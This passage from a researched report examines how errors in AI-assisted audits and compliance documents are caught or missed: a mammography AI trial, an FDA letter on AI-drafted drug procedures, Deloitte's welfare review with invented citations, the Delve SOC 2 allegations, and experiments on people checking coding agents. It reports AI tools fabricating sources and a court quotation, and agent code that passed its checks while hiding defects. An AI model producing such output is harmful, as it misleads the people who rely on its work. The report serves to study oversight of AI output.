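| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
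| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). This is good evidence that the AI-supported method was not much worse, but does not establish that the method prevented interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the trial was not powered to show superiority. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

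The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 74% to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two thirds of the gain seems to come from cancers that would not have surfaced before the next round. Finding them early may help many women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the result more hopefully, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

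### Why MASAI succeeded where CAD had not

Random assignment and follow-up make MASAI's result more credible than the American comparisons, in which clinics and radiologists chose when to use CAD. Better software is probably part of the reason the result was favourable. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past mammograms and found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would have read those examinations.

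How radiologists used the software also mattered. CAD gave a reader more marks to dismiss, whereas MASAI's software also directed a second radiologist to the examinations most likely to contain cancer. If it gave a cancer a low score, a radiologist could still recall the woman. MASAI cannot separate the effects of the scores and the marks, and it does not show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer. But such mistakes would have added to the interval cancers, and the total number of interval cancers did not rise.

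In another randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, researchers used AI to select women with a clean mammogram whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an additional MRI scan or no scan. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the main outcome combined interval cancers with cancers that were already large or had reached the lymph nodes, over 27 months. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the women who had MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". The comparison shows the value of following a clean report with a different kind of test in women the AI had selected, but it does not show how much better the AI chose than another method would have.

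A larger trial in the UK, called EDITH, is about to test whether software can replace the second reader. It plans to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

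### Audits whose errors stay hidden

Until January 2026, MASAI's researchers could report that AI-supported reading found more cancers with less work, but not whether it also missed more. Evidence about AI-written audits often has the same gap. A missed cancer tends to be found later, whatever the mammogram report said, and a registry records it. But an unsupported claim in a safety assessment may never be discovered, and if it is, usually nobody traces it back to the audit.

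MASAI's radiologists could also examine the images themselves and disagree with the software, which a lay reader of an AI-written audit usually cannot do. The trial therefore supports replacing one of two radiologists with software in most cases, but it provides no evidence about replacing both.

Even where the truth emerges, measuring it takes many cases and a long time. MASAI recorded only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, and its results on them appeared three years after the last woman joined. By then a newer version of the software existed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for the old version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. Testing the update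 only on cancers that radiologists had already found would have shown a clear improvement, but would not have revealed that the update was no better at flagging the ones they had missed.

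## Two AI-written compliance documents, a drug maker's procedures and a welfare review

A drug maker in Michigan used AI to write its manufacturing procedures and never learned of a basic legal requirement. Inspectors found the omission when they visited the factory. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a review that cited nonexistent books and quoted words a judge never wrote. A reader exposed these fabrications within two months, starting with only the report.

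### A drug maker that had not validated its process

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant over three days in October 2025. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter issued the following April, lists the violations. The company told investigators it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written specifications (the limits a product must meet), procedures, and master production records (the standing instructions for making a batch).

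These were compliance documents, not an audit, because nobody had examined the factory and stated a conclusion. But the owner seems to have relied on them as evidence that the company was following the law, much as a lender relies on audited accounts.

The investigators found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, in which a manufacturer proves that its process reliably yields the intended product. For an ointment, a company might make several batches to the written instructions and sample the top, middle and bottom of the tank to show that the active ingredient is evenly mixed. Testing a few finished jars gives much weaker evidence about the rest. When the investigators raised the missing validation, the owner said she had not known it was required because the AI agent had never told her.

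Under US law, the company's quality unit was responsible for catching this. The unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications, review each batch's record before release, and ensure that adequate production controls exist. The FDA found that Purolea's unit had failed in all these duties. The agency treated the failure to review the AI drafts as a violation in itself, but did not object to using AI to write them.

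The investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves at the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients, some of which carried a high risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere. It relied on suppliers' certificates for the quality of its ingredients, without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved drugs.

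It is hard to say how much of this to blame on AI. The FDA removed the name of the AI product from the public letter and did not describe what the company had asked it. The only evidence about why the validation was missing is the owner's reply, which is also an excuse. The company could have noticed the insects without AI, and a company in this state might well have skipped validation anyway. The case shows that a company can have AI-written procedures and still seriously break the law without its owner noticing, but not how often this happens.

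Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear everything the AI produces or recommends. The FDA also told the company to give notice before resuming and to explain how it would verify the products still on sale. The FDA advised hiring a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

### Why rereading does not expose an omission

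A human reviewer of the kind the FDA requires can catch a wrong temperature or a garbled instruction by reading the document, but can catch an omission only by knowing what should have been there. Suppose a company that makes only cosmetics and a company that makes drugs have identical procedures, which do not mention process validation. The cosmetics company's procedures may be complete, because the drug-manufacturing rules do not apply to it, but the drug maker's are not. The drug maker cannot discover this by rereading them.

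To find omissions in a compliance document, a reader needs a list of requirements from another source and must check which page addresses each one. For drug makers, that list is in the public regulations, and the FDA's letter cites the relevant sections by number. Going through them is tedious, but it takes far less expertise than designing a validation study or evaluating one.

The list also has to be independent of whoever wrote the document. If one AI agent writes both the procedures and the checklist, a requirement missing from the first is likely to be missing from the second. A different AI system would help to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Process validation is so basic that a current model would probably include it if asked to list the FDA's rules on drug manufacturing. But Purolea's owner would still have had to think of asking, and could not have known whether the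 new list was complete.

Lists have limits too, because a plant can have a written validation procedure that nobody has carried out. The investigators therefore compared the rules with the plant itself as well as with its documents. A list also contains only what somebody has already thought of. Drug regulators have had decades to write theirs, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a new AI system could cause harm, so a reader of its safety assessment has less to compare it with.

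### A welfare review with invented sources

Australians who receive unemployment payments must meet conditions such as attending appointments. An IT system called the Targeted Compliance Framework automates the penalties for those who don't. In December 2024 the government's employment department hired Deloitte to review whether the system, including its code, followed the law and the department's policies. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the review cost A$440,000 (US$290,000).

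This was an audit in the ordinary sense. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully and found that the system applied penalties without sufficient safeguards, according to *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025), a statement by ACOSS, Australia's main association of welfare charities.

Much of what happened next is public, because the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released its correspondence under freedom-of-information law.

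| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Department staff send Deloitte a list of faults in the draft's footnotes |
| 4 July | Date of the final report |
| 22 August | A journalist asks about four sources that seem to be invented or wrong |
| 27 August | The journalist asks about an invented court quotation |
| 2 September | Deloitte tells the Department of Finance that AI tools caused errors in the citations |
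| 26 September | Deloitte delivers corrected documents; the new report appears online a week later |
| 14 October | Deloitte Australia's chief executive apologises |
| 3 February 2026 | A further corrected version replaces the report |

The nonexistent source cited most often was a book on administrative justice in the welfare state. The final report attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and cited specific pages in six footnotes. Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist, and neither did a second book under her name. The report also cited a nonexistent article by another scholar, Carolyn Adams, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, who writes on welfare law.

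The invented quotation concerned a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to claim that people owed it money. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025), Deloitte attributed the quotation to "Justice Davis" and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the decision. The judge's name is Davies, and the journalist pointed out that the court's orders contain no paragraphs with those numbers. In three places, the report's reference for the case led to an unrelated migration case. Department staff also found that the report cited a run of nonexistent sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act, one of the laws governing the system under review.

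### Who noticed, and who could have

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed Crawford's supposed book when he read the report. Crawford was a colleague, but he had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. He told the Associated Press that the false quotation was more serious than the false references, because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report.

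Rudge needed expertise to become suspicious, but almost anyone could have confirmed the suspicion by searching a library catalogue or writing to Crawford. An invented reference, unlike an omission, gives a reader something specific to look up.

Few readers check a report's references, and those who do may check the wrong thing. Three days before the final report, department staff tested links in the draft and found broken ones in eleven footnotes. They listed these as "formatting issues" and asked Deloitte to fix them. This check missed the invented books and articles because their footnotes contained no links. Two web addresses in the final report also ended in a website's name followed by a plus sign and a number, which looks like a leftover from how ChatGPT labels its sources. When staff later went through every footnote, they marked one of the two as accurate.

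That later check, made after the journalist's questions, shows what careful non-specialists can do once they have a reason to check. Staff looked up each source in both documents and recorded whether they could find it. They could not find about ten works beyond the ones the journalist had named, though some of these may exist. They questioned the number of an Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but accepted the same wrong number in two others.

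Their check also could not establish whether a real source supported the claim it was cited for. The journalist had questioned whether Carney's article supported Deloitte's recommendation about the IT system's design. Deloitte answered that the supposed conflict was "largely academic". A reader has to study the article and know something about welfare administration to decide who is right.

### What the AI tools did and what Deloitte disclosed

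The July report did not disclose any use of AI. The revised report's methodology section discloses the use of a set of tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which the department had licensed and hosted on its own cloud service. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the stated purpose was to fill "traceability and documentation gaps".

But Deloitte had told the government that other tools were responsible for the false references. In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that the department had agreed to the GPT-4o tools for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI system, to complete a list of sources and draft citations in the required style and to shorten a summary of the robo-debt case. Deloitte's later list of revisions for the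 department included a disclosure of the code-analysis tools but not of ChatGPT or MyAssist, so a reader of the new report could easily blame the wrong tool. In October, the Associated Press asked Deloitte whether AI had generated the errors. Deloitte did not respond, although it had confirmed this to the Department of Finance five weeks earlier.

Deloitte's explanation fits some of the errors well. Citation styles require full titles and page numbers, and a language model that lacks them may supply plausible ones. Two of the faulty citations look like real sources that a tool garbled. Deloitte replaced the citation to a nonexistent book by Crawford with one to a chapter she had co-written for a collection from the same publisher and year, and the Carney citation had the right journal, volume and year.

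The replacement for the Adams article fits less well. The invented article, dated 2012, was about lessons from the social security system. Deloitte's proposed replacement was a 2014 article in a different journal about the structure of the office of Australia's information commissioner. It shares little with the original except the author's name, and Deloitte added a second reference, by other writers, to the same footnote. Deloitte seems more likely to have searched for a substitute than to have recovered a source that somebody had read.

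Deloitte's account of its own checking also changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output, correcting some errors and missing others. In an October letter published by the Australian parliament (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

In a letter of 8 September, part of a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the department objected that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the errors. It asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. The finance department later confirmed that Deloitte had done so, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a statement from the Australian Greens, who wanted a full refund.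 Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers.

### Whether the findings still stand

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. It wrote in the corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025) that the updates "in no way impact or affect" them. The department told the public much the same.

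The first time Deloitte gave this assurance, it could not have known whether it was true. About three hours after the department passed on the journalist's questions, Deloitte sent back a draft press statement. In it, Deloitte stood by the findings and added that "the content of each article referenced is accurate", though at least one of the articles did not exist. The later assurance deserves more weight because it followed a review under Deloitte's chief risk officer. But Deloitte was still reviewing its own work, and the report needed correcting again four months later. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), does not specify what was wrong that time.

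The main conclusion is probably right. If staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist only at the end, the false citations came after the analysis. Deloitte also examined the system's code and drew on interviews and internal documents, which are more relevant to how an IT system works than articles on legal theory. In the same month that the department released the review, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled people's payments under the framework, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*. The government paused parts of the system and planned to restart it in phases from 26 October 2026, after months of work on legal safeguards, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

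The Ombudsman's support for the review is limited. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the first of two planned reports, examined whether the agencies had cancelled payments lawfully. It did not repeat Deloitte's examination of the code, for which Deloitte had also used AI. Outsiders cannot repeat it either, because the interviews and documents are not public. The department had commissioned the review to get independent advice, and when Deloitte sent its draft statement, an official replied that she could not approve it because it rested on Deloitte's own processes and assertions. Readers therefore have to take Deloitte's word for the technical detail. The legal passages deserve the least trust because they contained the false quotation and the references to nonexistent sections.

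If Deloitte could delete or replace a source without changing any finding, as its defence claims, then no finding depended on that source. Rudge made this point when he said Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. A lay reader would have taken the more than one hundred footnotes as a sign of research, but some of the works they cited did not exist.

Deloitte's report also differed from most faulty audits because it warned of problems in the welfare system, so a reader who trusted it too much would have been worried rather than reassured. The greater risk was that its errors would lead people to dismiss a warning that was probably correct. The department raised a similar concern with Deloitte, writing that the errors could undermine the credibility of the analysis and recommendations.

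### False references at other large firms

Ghani, an accounting manager who reviewed these incidents for the magazine of ACCA, an accountancy body, lists three more. In November 2025 Deloitte's Canadian firm acknowledged similar errors in a report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador and submitted an amended version. In May 2026 EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty points after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were false. The report's summary gave the value of the whole loyalty points market as more than US$200 billion, with 30–50% of the points unused, but later pages gave US$200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. In June GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that case studies in a KPMG International publication about AI agents were inaccurate.

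Ghani argues that ordinary review procedures are designed to catch human errors, such as a wrong calculation, and so miss the errors AI makes. That may explain why reviewers missed the false references, but a reviewer who compared the EY report's summary with the rest of the report would have seen that the figures contradicted each other. The EY and KPMG publications were not audits, and fewer people may have read them closely before release than would have read an audit.

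All these cases involve fabrications or visible contradictions, but public incidents are a poor guide to whether such errors are more common than omissions. A journalist or a detection company can look up hundreds of references without knowing the subject, and a nonexistent book makes a clear news story. Finding an omission in a consultant's report requires knowing the subject well enough to work out what the consultant should have covered.

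### What executives believe about AI output

Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident that AI output is accurate without human review. In the same survey, 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva sells software for producing traceable company reports, so it benefits if executives worry about AI errors.

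Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that the survey asked about confidence in AI output in annual reports, and that 45% of executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* puts the figure for practitioners slightly lower, at 76%. It also reports that 89% of investors surveyed were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures, and that 47% actively looked for errors.

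The two headline figures do not necessarily conflict, because an executive could reasonably believe that AI is usually accurate and sometimes wrong. If every executive answered both questions, at least 10% were in both the 84% who were confident in AI output and the 26% who knew of an error that got out. The survey did not measure how accurate the output was, so it cannot show whether too many executives were confident.

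The 26% is the share of executives who knew of at least one such error, regardless of how many AI-assisted documents their company had published, so it is not an error rate. It also includes only errors that internal auditors found. The other 74% includes executives whose companies had no errors of this kind and any whose auditors missed them or never looked.

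## Security compliance reports at scale and the allegations against Delve

Anonymous investigators accuse Delve, an American start-up that sells security compliance software, of writing auditors' conclusions in advance. Delve denies it, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter as of early December 2026. The main evidence emerged only after hundreds of draft audit reports for Delve's customers leaked and somebody compared them, whereas anyone with a single copy of Deloitte's welfare review could look up the invented books it cited.

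### What a SOC 2 report is and who relies on it

Companies hand customer data to suppliers such as cloud services and payroll processors. A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report describes the measures, called controls, that a supplier takes to protect that data, and gives an auditor's opinion on them. It normally covers security, and can also cover availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may issue one, under the standards of the AICPA, their American professional body. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

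The supplier pays for its own audit, and its customers rely on the report. Suppose a hospital wants to buy scheduling software from a start-up. The hospital's purchasing department asks for a SOC 2 report, the start-up hires an auditor to produce one, and the department files it. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, explains that these reports are restricted to readers who know enough about the supplier's system and services. A purchasing department often has nobody with that knowledge.

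Such a department can easily read too much into the report. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026) stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), describes a Type II report as a statement that specific controls worked during a limited period, not a guarantee of security.

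### What compliance platforms do

Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for these audits. A typical platform connects to a company's systems and collects evidence in one place, so staff don't have to send the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. It also supplies templates for security policies and passes the finished file to an auditor. Most vendors are not CPA firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of audit firms that can. According to the February article, these firms are often small and sometimes have operations overseas. Some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours.

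Accountants quoted in that article accept that the platforms make evidence easier to collect, but they worry that the promised speed pushes auditors to cut corners. KPMG warns that a platform may confirm that a control exists without showing that it works. For example, a program can find a company's plan for responding to a break-in but can't determine whether the staff could carry it out. These critics may be right, but they also have a commercial reason to complain, because they sell slower and more expensive audits.

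### The leaked reports

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and promised customers compliance in days using AI agents. The company raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation, according to Delve's *Announcing Our Series A*. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to the public.

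*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous investigation published in March 2026, gives the fullest account of the leak. Its author claims to work for a Delve customer and to have pooled material with people at other customers. The table compares the usual division of labour in a SOC 2 report with the investigators' account of Delve's drafts. It omits the report's optional last part, which is for extra information.

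| Part of the report | Who should write it | What customers added to Delve's draft, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | Auditor | Nothing |
| Management's assertion that the report is accurate | Company | A signature |
| Description of the company's systems | Company | Two or three paragraphs, a network diagram and an organisation chart |
| Controls, tests and results | Company lists the controls, auditor writes the tests and results | Nothing |

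The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for sentences from the system description. One about security software appeared in 493 reports, and one with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes this as 493 near-identical reports, but the search shows only that 493 reports share a sentence, which could also happen if honest reports were written from a template.

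The auditors' findings are harder to explain, because all 259 Type II reports stated that the same four controls could not be tested since the events that would trigger them had not happened. If these findings were true, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, lost a customer or significantly changed anyone's role during the period its report covered. The fourth control was cyber insurance, but the finding under it was about incidents and did not mention insurance. The finding on security incidents was missing the same word in every report ("because there no security incidents").

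If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 2 in a million. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the combined chance would be only 7%. Together with the repeated slip in wording, this makes it very likely that somebody wrote these findings without looking at the individual companies.

Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the company had supplied its description or signature. In one draft, which looks like a test of the software, somebody had typed "g" as the company's name, and the draft still included an "Independent Service Auditor's Report".

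But these were drafts, and an auditor could start from standard wording and correct it after testing, which DeepDelver says the auditors did not do. The final report of one company, Ziina, differed from the draft only in the audit firm's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same of every other company in the spreadsheet but shows the comparison for only a few. The case against the auditors depends mostly on this claim, which anyone who collected enough of the final reports could check.

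The investigators also allege that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers used two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. They describe both as Indian operations with American addresses that signed whatever they received. An auditor's location is weak evidence of the quality of its work, and whether a licensed accountant tested the controls matters more.

### Delve's reply and what has happened since

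In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies issuing audit reports or faking evidence. It describes itself as an automation platform with more than 1,700 customers, and says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls themselves and issue the final reports. It attributes the overlap between reports to the standard sets of controls that many customers adopt, and says that its templates came from auditors. According to Infinity Compliance, Kaushik has compared Delve to tax-preparation software and said, "We have never signed an audit report."

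Standard controls would explain why hundreds of reports list the same measures and even the same tests, but not why 259 companies had the same results. The point about signatures also doesn't answer the accusation that Delve wrote conclusions for others to sign. By Delve's own account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test anything. If auditors supplied the template, they share the responsibility, but any conclusions in it were still written before the tests.

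Delve's position softened within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that touched audit workflows, and offering all active customers free re-audits. In a December email that the investigators reproduce, he had assured customers that they were in compliance and that their audit reports were valid. The new measures suggest that Delve no longer expected customers to rely on the old reports alone, though they are not an admission of fraud, and Delve may have offered the re-audits simply to calm its customers.

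Kaushik also blamed a cyberattack, saying that somebody bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied its audit-tracking spreadsheet. In December he had attributed the exposure to human error. Both explanations could be true, since an intruder can copy a file that an employee has carelessly shared. Either way, the spreadsheet came from Delve, and the dispute is about what the drafts in it were for.

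According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its programme, a move Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the customers Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. WeMoral mentions a class action, but it is weak support on its own because it also presents disputed allegations as fact. These departures show that Delve lost the confidence of some partners, but they do not establish who wrote the conclusions in the final reports.

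### How much of the process was AI

Delve marketed its product as "AI-native", but the process the investigators describe resembles a mail merge. A script took a company's name, website and cloud provider from a row of the spreadsheet and inserted them into fixed text. The paragraphs on network security differed only in the cloud provider's name. Some cells contained error messages typical of an ordinary script. Delve points to more than 120 integrations with other software and more than 600 automated tests, but neither necessarily involves AI.

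One of the two AI features DeepDelver mentions was a chatbot, and more than half the time its answer to the author was that the evidence on the platform was insufficient. If this is accurate, the customer carried on despite a useful warning from the AI.

The other feature answered security questionnaires from a customer's clients. Kaushik defends the product by citing that it completed about 70% of one questionnaire, but that figure includes answers whether or not they were correct. The feature drew on the company's policies, which the company had adopted unchanged from Delve's templates. It therefore answered that the company managed its laptops centrally and regularly practised restoring backups, neither of which was true, according to the author. A client who compared the questionnaire with the policies would have found that they agreed, but this was correlated evidence, because the answers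 came from the policies and could repeat their errors.

### Why customers did not notice

A Delve customer normally saw only its own report, because SOC 2 reports contain confidential details such as network diagrams and companies do not usually share them. A customer could have noticed the missing word or the odd finding about insurance, but would probably have taken either for a slip. It could not tell from its own report that 258 other companies' reports had the same slip.

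However, customers could see problems with their own evidence. The author describes accepting ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and policies that the company did not follow. Delve reassured the company that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit, and its website listed a post titled "How Every Delve Customer Passes Their SOC 2 Audit". A perfect pass rate could mean that companies fix their problems before the auditor arrives, but it could equally mean that the audit never detects problems.

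The price was another clue that a non-expert could notice. According to the author, Delve first asked for $15,000 and then agreed to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The author says the company received only an automated scan.

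This customer knew that some of its claims were false and kept quiet because it needed the report to win business, unlike the small businesses whose accessibility overlays left them with faults they could not see. The companies it sold to had more reason to check. The author writes that quite a few never opened the report, but the stricter ones asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The customer had no real penetration test to show, and it lost several deals while trying to do the work properly. Those buyers exposed the problem by asking for one document that the report implied should exist, without comparing any reports.

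### Comparing reports from one producer

People who handle many SOC 2 reports had noticed the pattern before the Delve investigation appeared. In the February article, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some high-volume producers, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". The groups best placed to compare reports are the platforms, the audit firms, large companies with many suppliers, and peer reviewers, the outside accountants who inspect a CPA firm's finished work.

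The AICPA has since built this comparison into peer review. In May, it warned reviewers that some firms produce SOC 2 audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). It classes such audits as "nonconforming", meaning that they break professional standards in important respects. The warning does not name Delve. The AICPA told reviewers that one file is often not enough. If they see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare about five audits led by different partners with one another and with the previous year's reports. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early and help them choose audits to examine.

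Comparing five reports will usually expose a firm that copies most of its reports, but not one that copies only some, because the sample must include at least two copies. If a firm copies half its reports from one template, five picked at random will include two or more copies 81% of the time, compared with 26% if it copies one in five.

Comparison also raises false alarms, because honest reports share a lot of text. Two start-ups with the same cloud provider and the same standard controls should have similar descriptions. A reviewer therefore learns more from the parts specific to each company, such as its risks, the sample sizes and the exceptions the auditor found. For example, the one leaked report that lacked the shared sentence had a detailed description written by the company itself, a subsidiary of a listed firm, but DeepDelver found that the report had the same tests and conclusions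 as all the others. According to the description, the audit covered security, privacy and three other areas, but the report listed only security tests. A reader with only that report could have found the mismatch by comparing its sections.

Proof that an auditor copied a report would not show that the audited company is insecure. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a statement from Delve customer Scape, maintains that Scape's controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true, but Scape's customers need evidence from someone other than Scape. The free re-audits could supply it, and publishing how many companies had serious gaps would also show the public how much the original reports had missed. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten controls at random and check that current evidence exists for each, which they can do without waiting for a new audit.

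Searching for repeated sentences worked on Delve's drafts because a script had copied the sentences word for word. A language model could word the same unsupported findings differently for each client, with no shared typing errors, and the search would find nothing. A reviewer would then have to compare the reports' claims, for instance by counting how many of a firm's clients supposedly lost no customers, and ask the auditor for the records behind a few of those claims.

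## Experiments with people checking the work of AI agents

People checking the work of AI agents missed 61% of the errors in one 2026 experiment and 46% in another, even though they had the material in front of them and knew that it might be wrong. The researchers could count the errors people caught and missed because they had planted the errors or already knew the right answers. Nobody outside Deloitte knows how many AI errors its staff caught or missed in the welfare report.

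### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. The tasks were ones a gym might need, such as adding up members' bills or ordering a waiting list. A coding agent wrote the code, and each participant decided when it was good enough to hand over.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the automated checks that every participant had to run. In the remaining two, it failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

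Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). Beginners fixed two of 12 (16.7%), intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but skill probably does help, since the trend across all 36 participants was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

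In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even the beginners could read and write simple scripts, which most recipients of an AI-written security report cannot do.

### Where the checking broke down

One task called for a function that calculates what each member owes by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a member had a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the function would return $50 instead of zero.

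The function treated refunds like cancellations. To find this error, the participant had to try a refund or read the code closely enough to notice it. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose it, and testing a cancelled charge would not, because the function handled cancellations correctly.

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each of the 71 cases got.

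| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for, which does not provide independent evidence that the code is correct. One participant ran the supplied tests and the compulsory checks and, when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that capitals should not matter. That participant tested the code with mixed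 letters, and it failed.

The defects varied widely in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. The overall 39% is an average over six defects, so a different six could have given a very different figure. Average confidence hardly varied with difficulty, ranging from 3.8 to 4.5 across the six tasks.

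Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They recognised the defects more often but did not check more often, since about 92% had gone beyond the compulsory checks in both halves. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, as one participant began to think there was a trap in the questions. People who act on audit reports rarely get such prompt feedback.

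### How long a warning lasts

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that finding a nonexistent article among an AI's citations had "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to the idea that this effect fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

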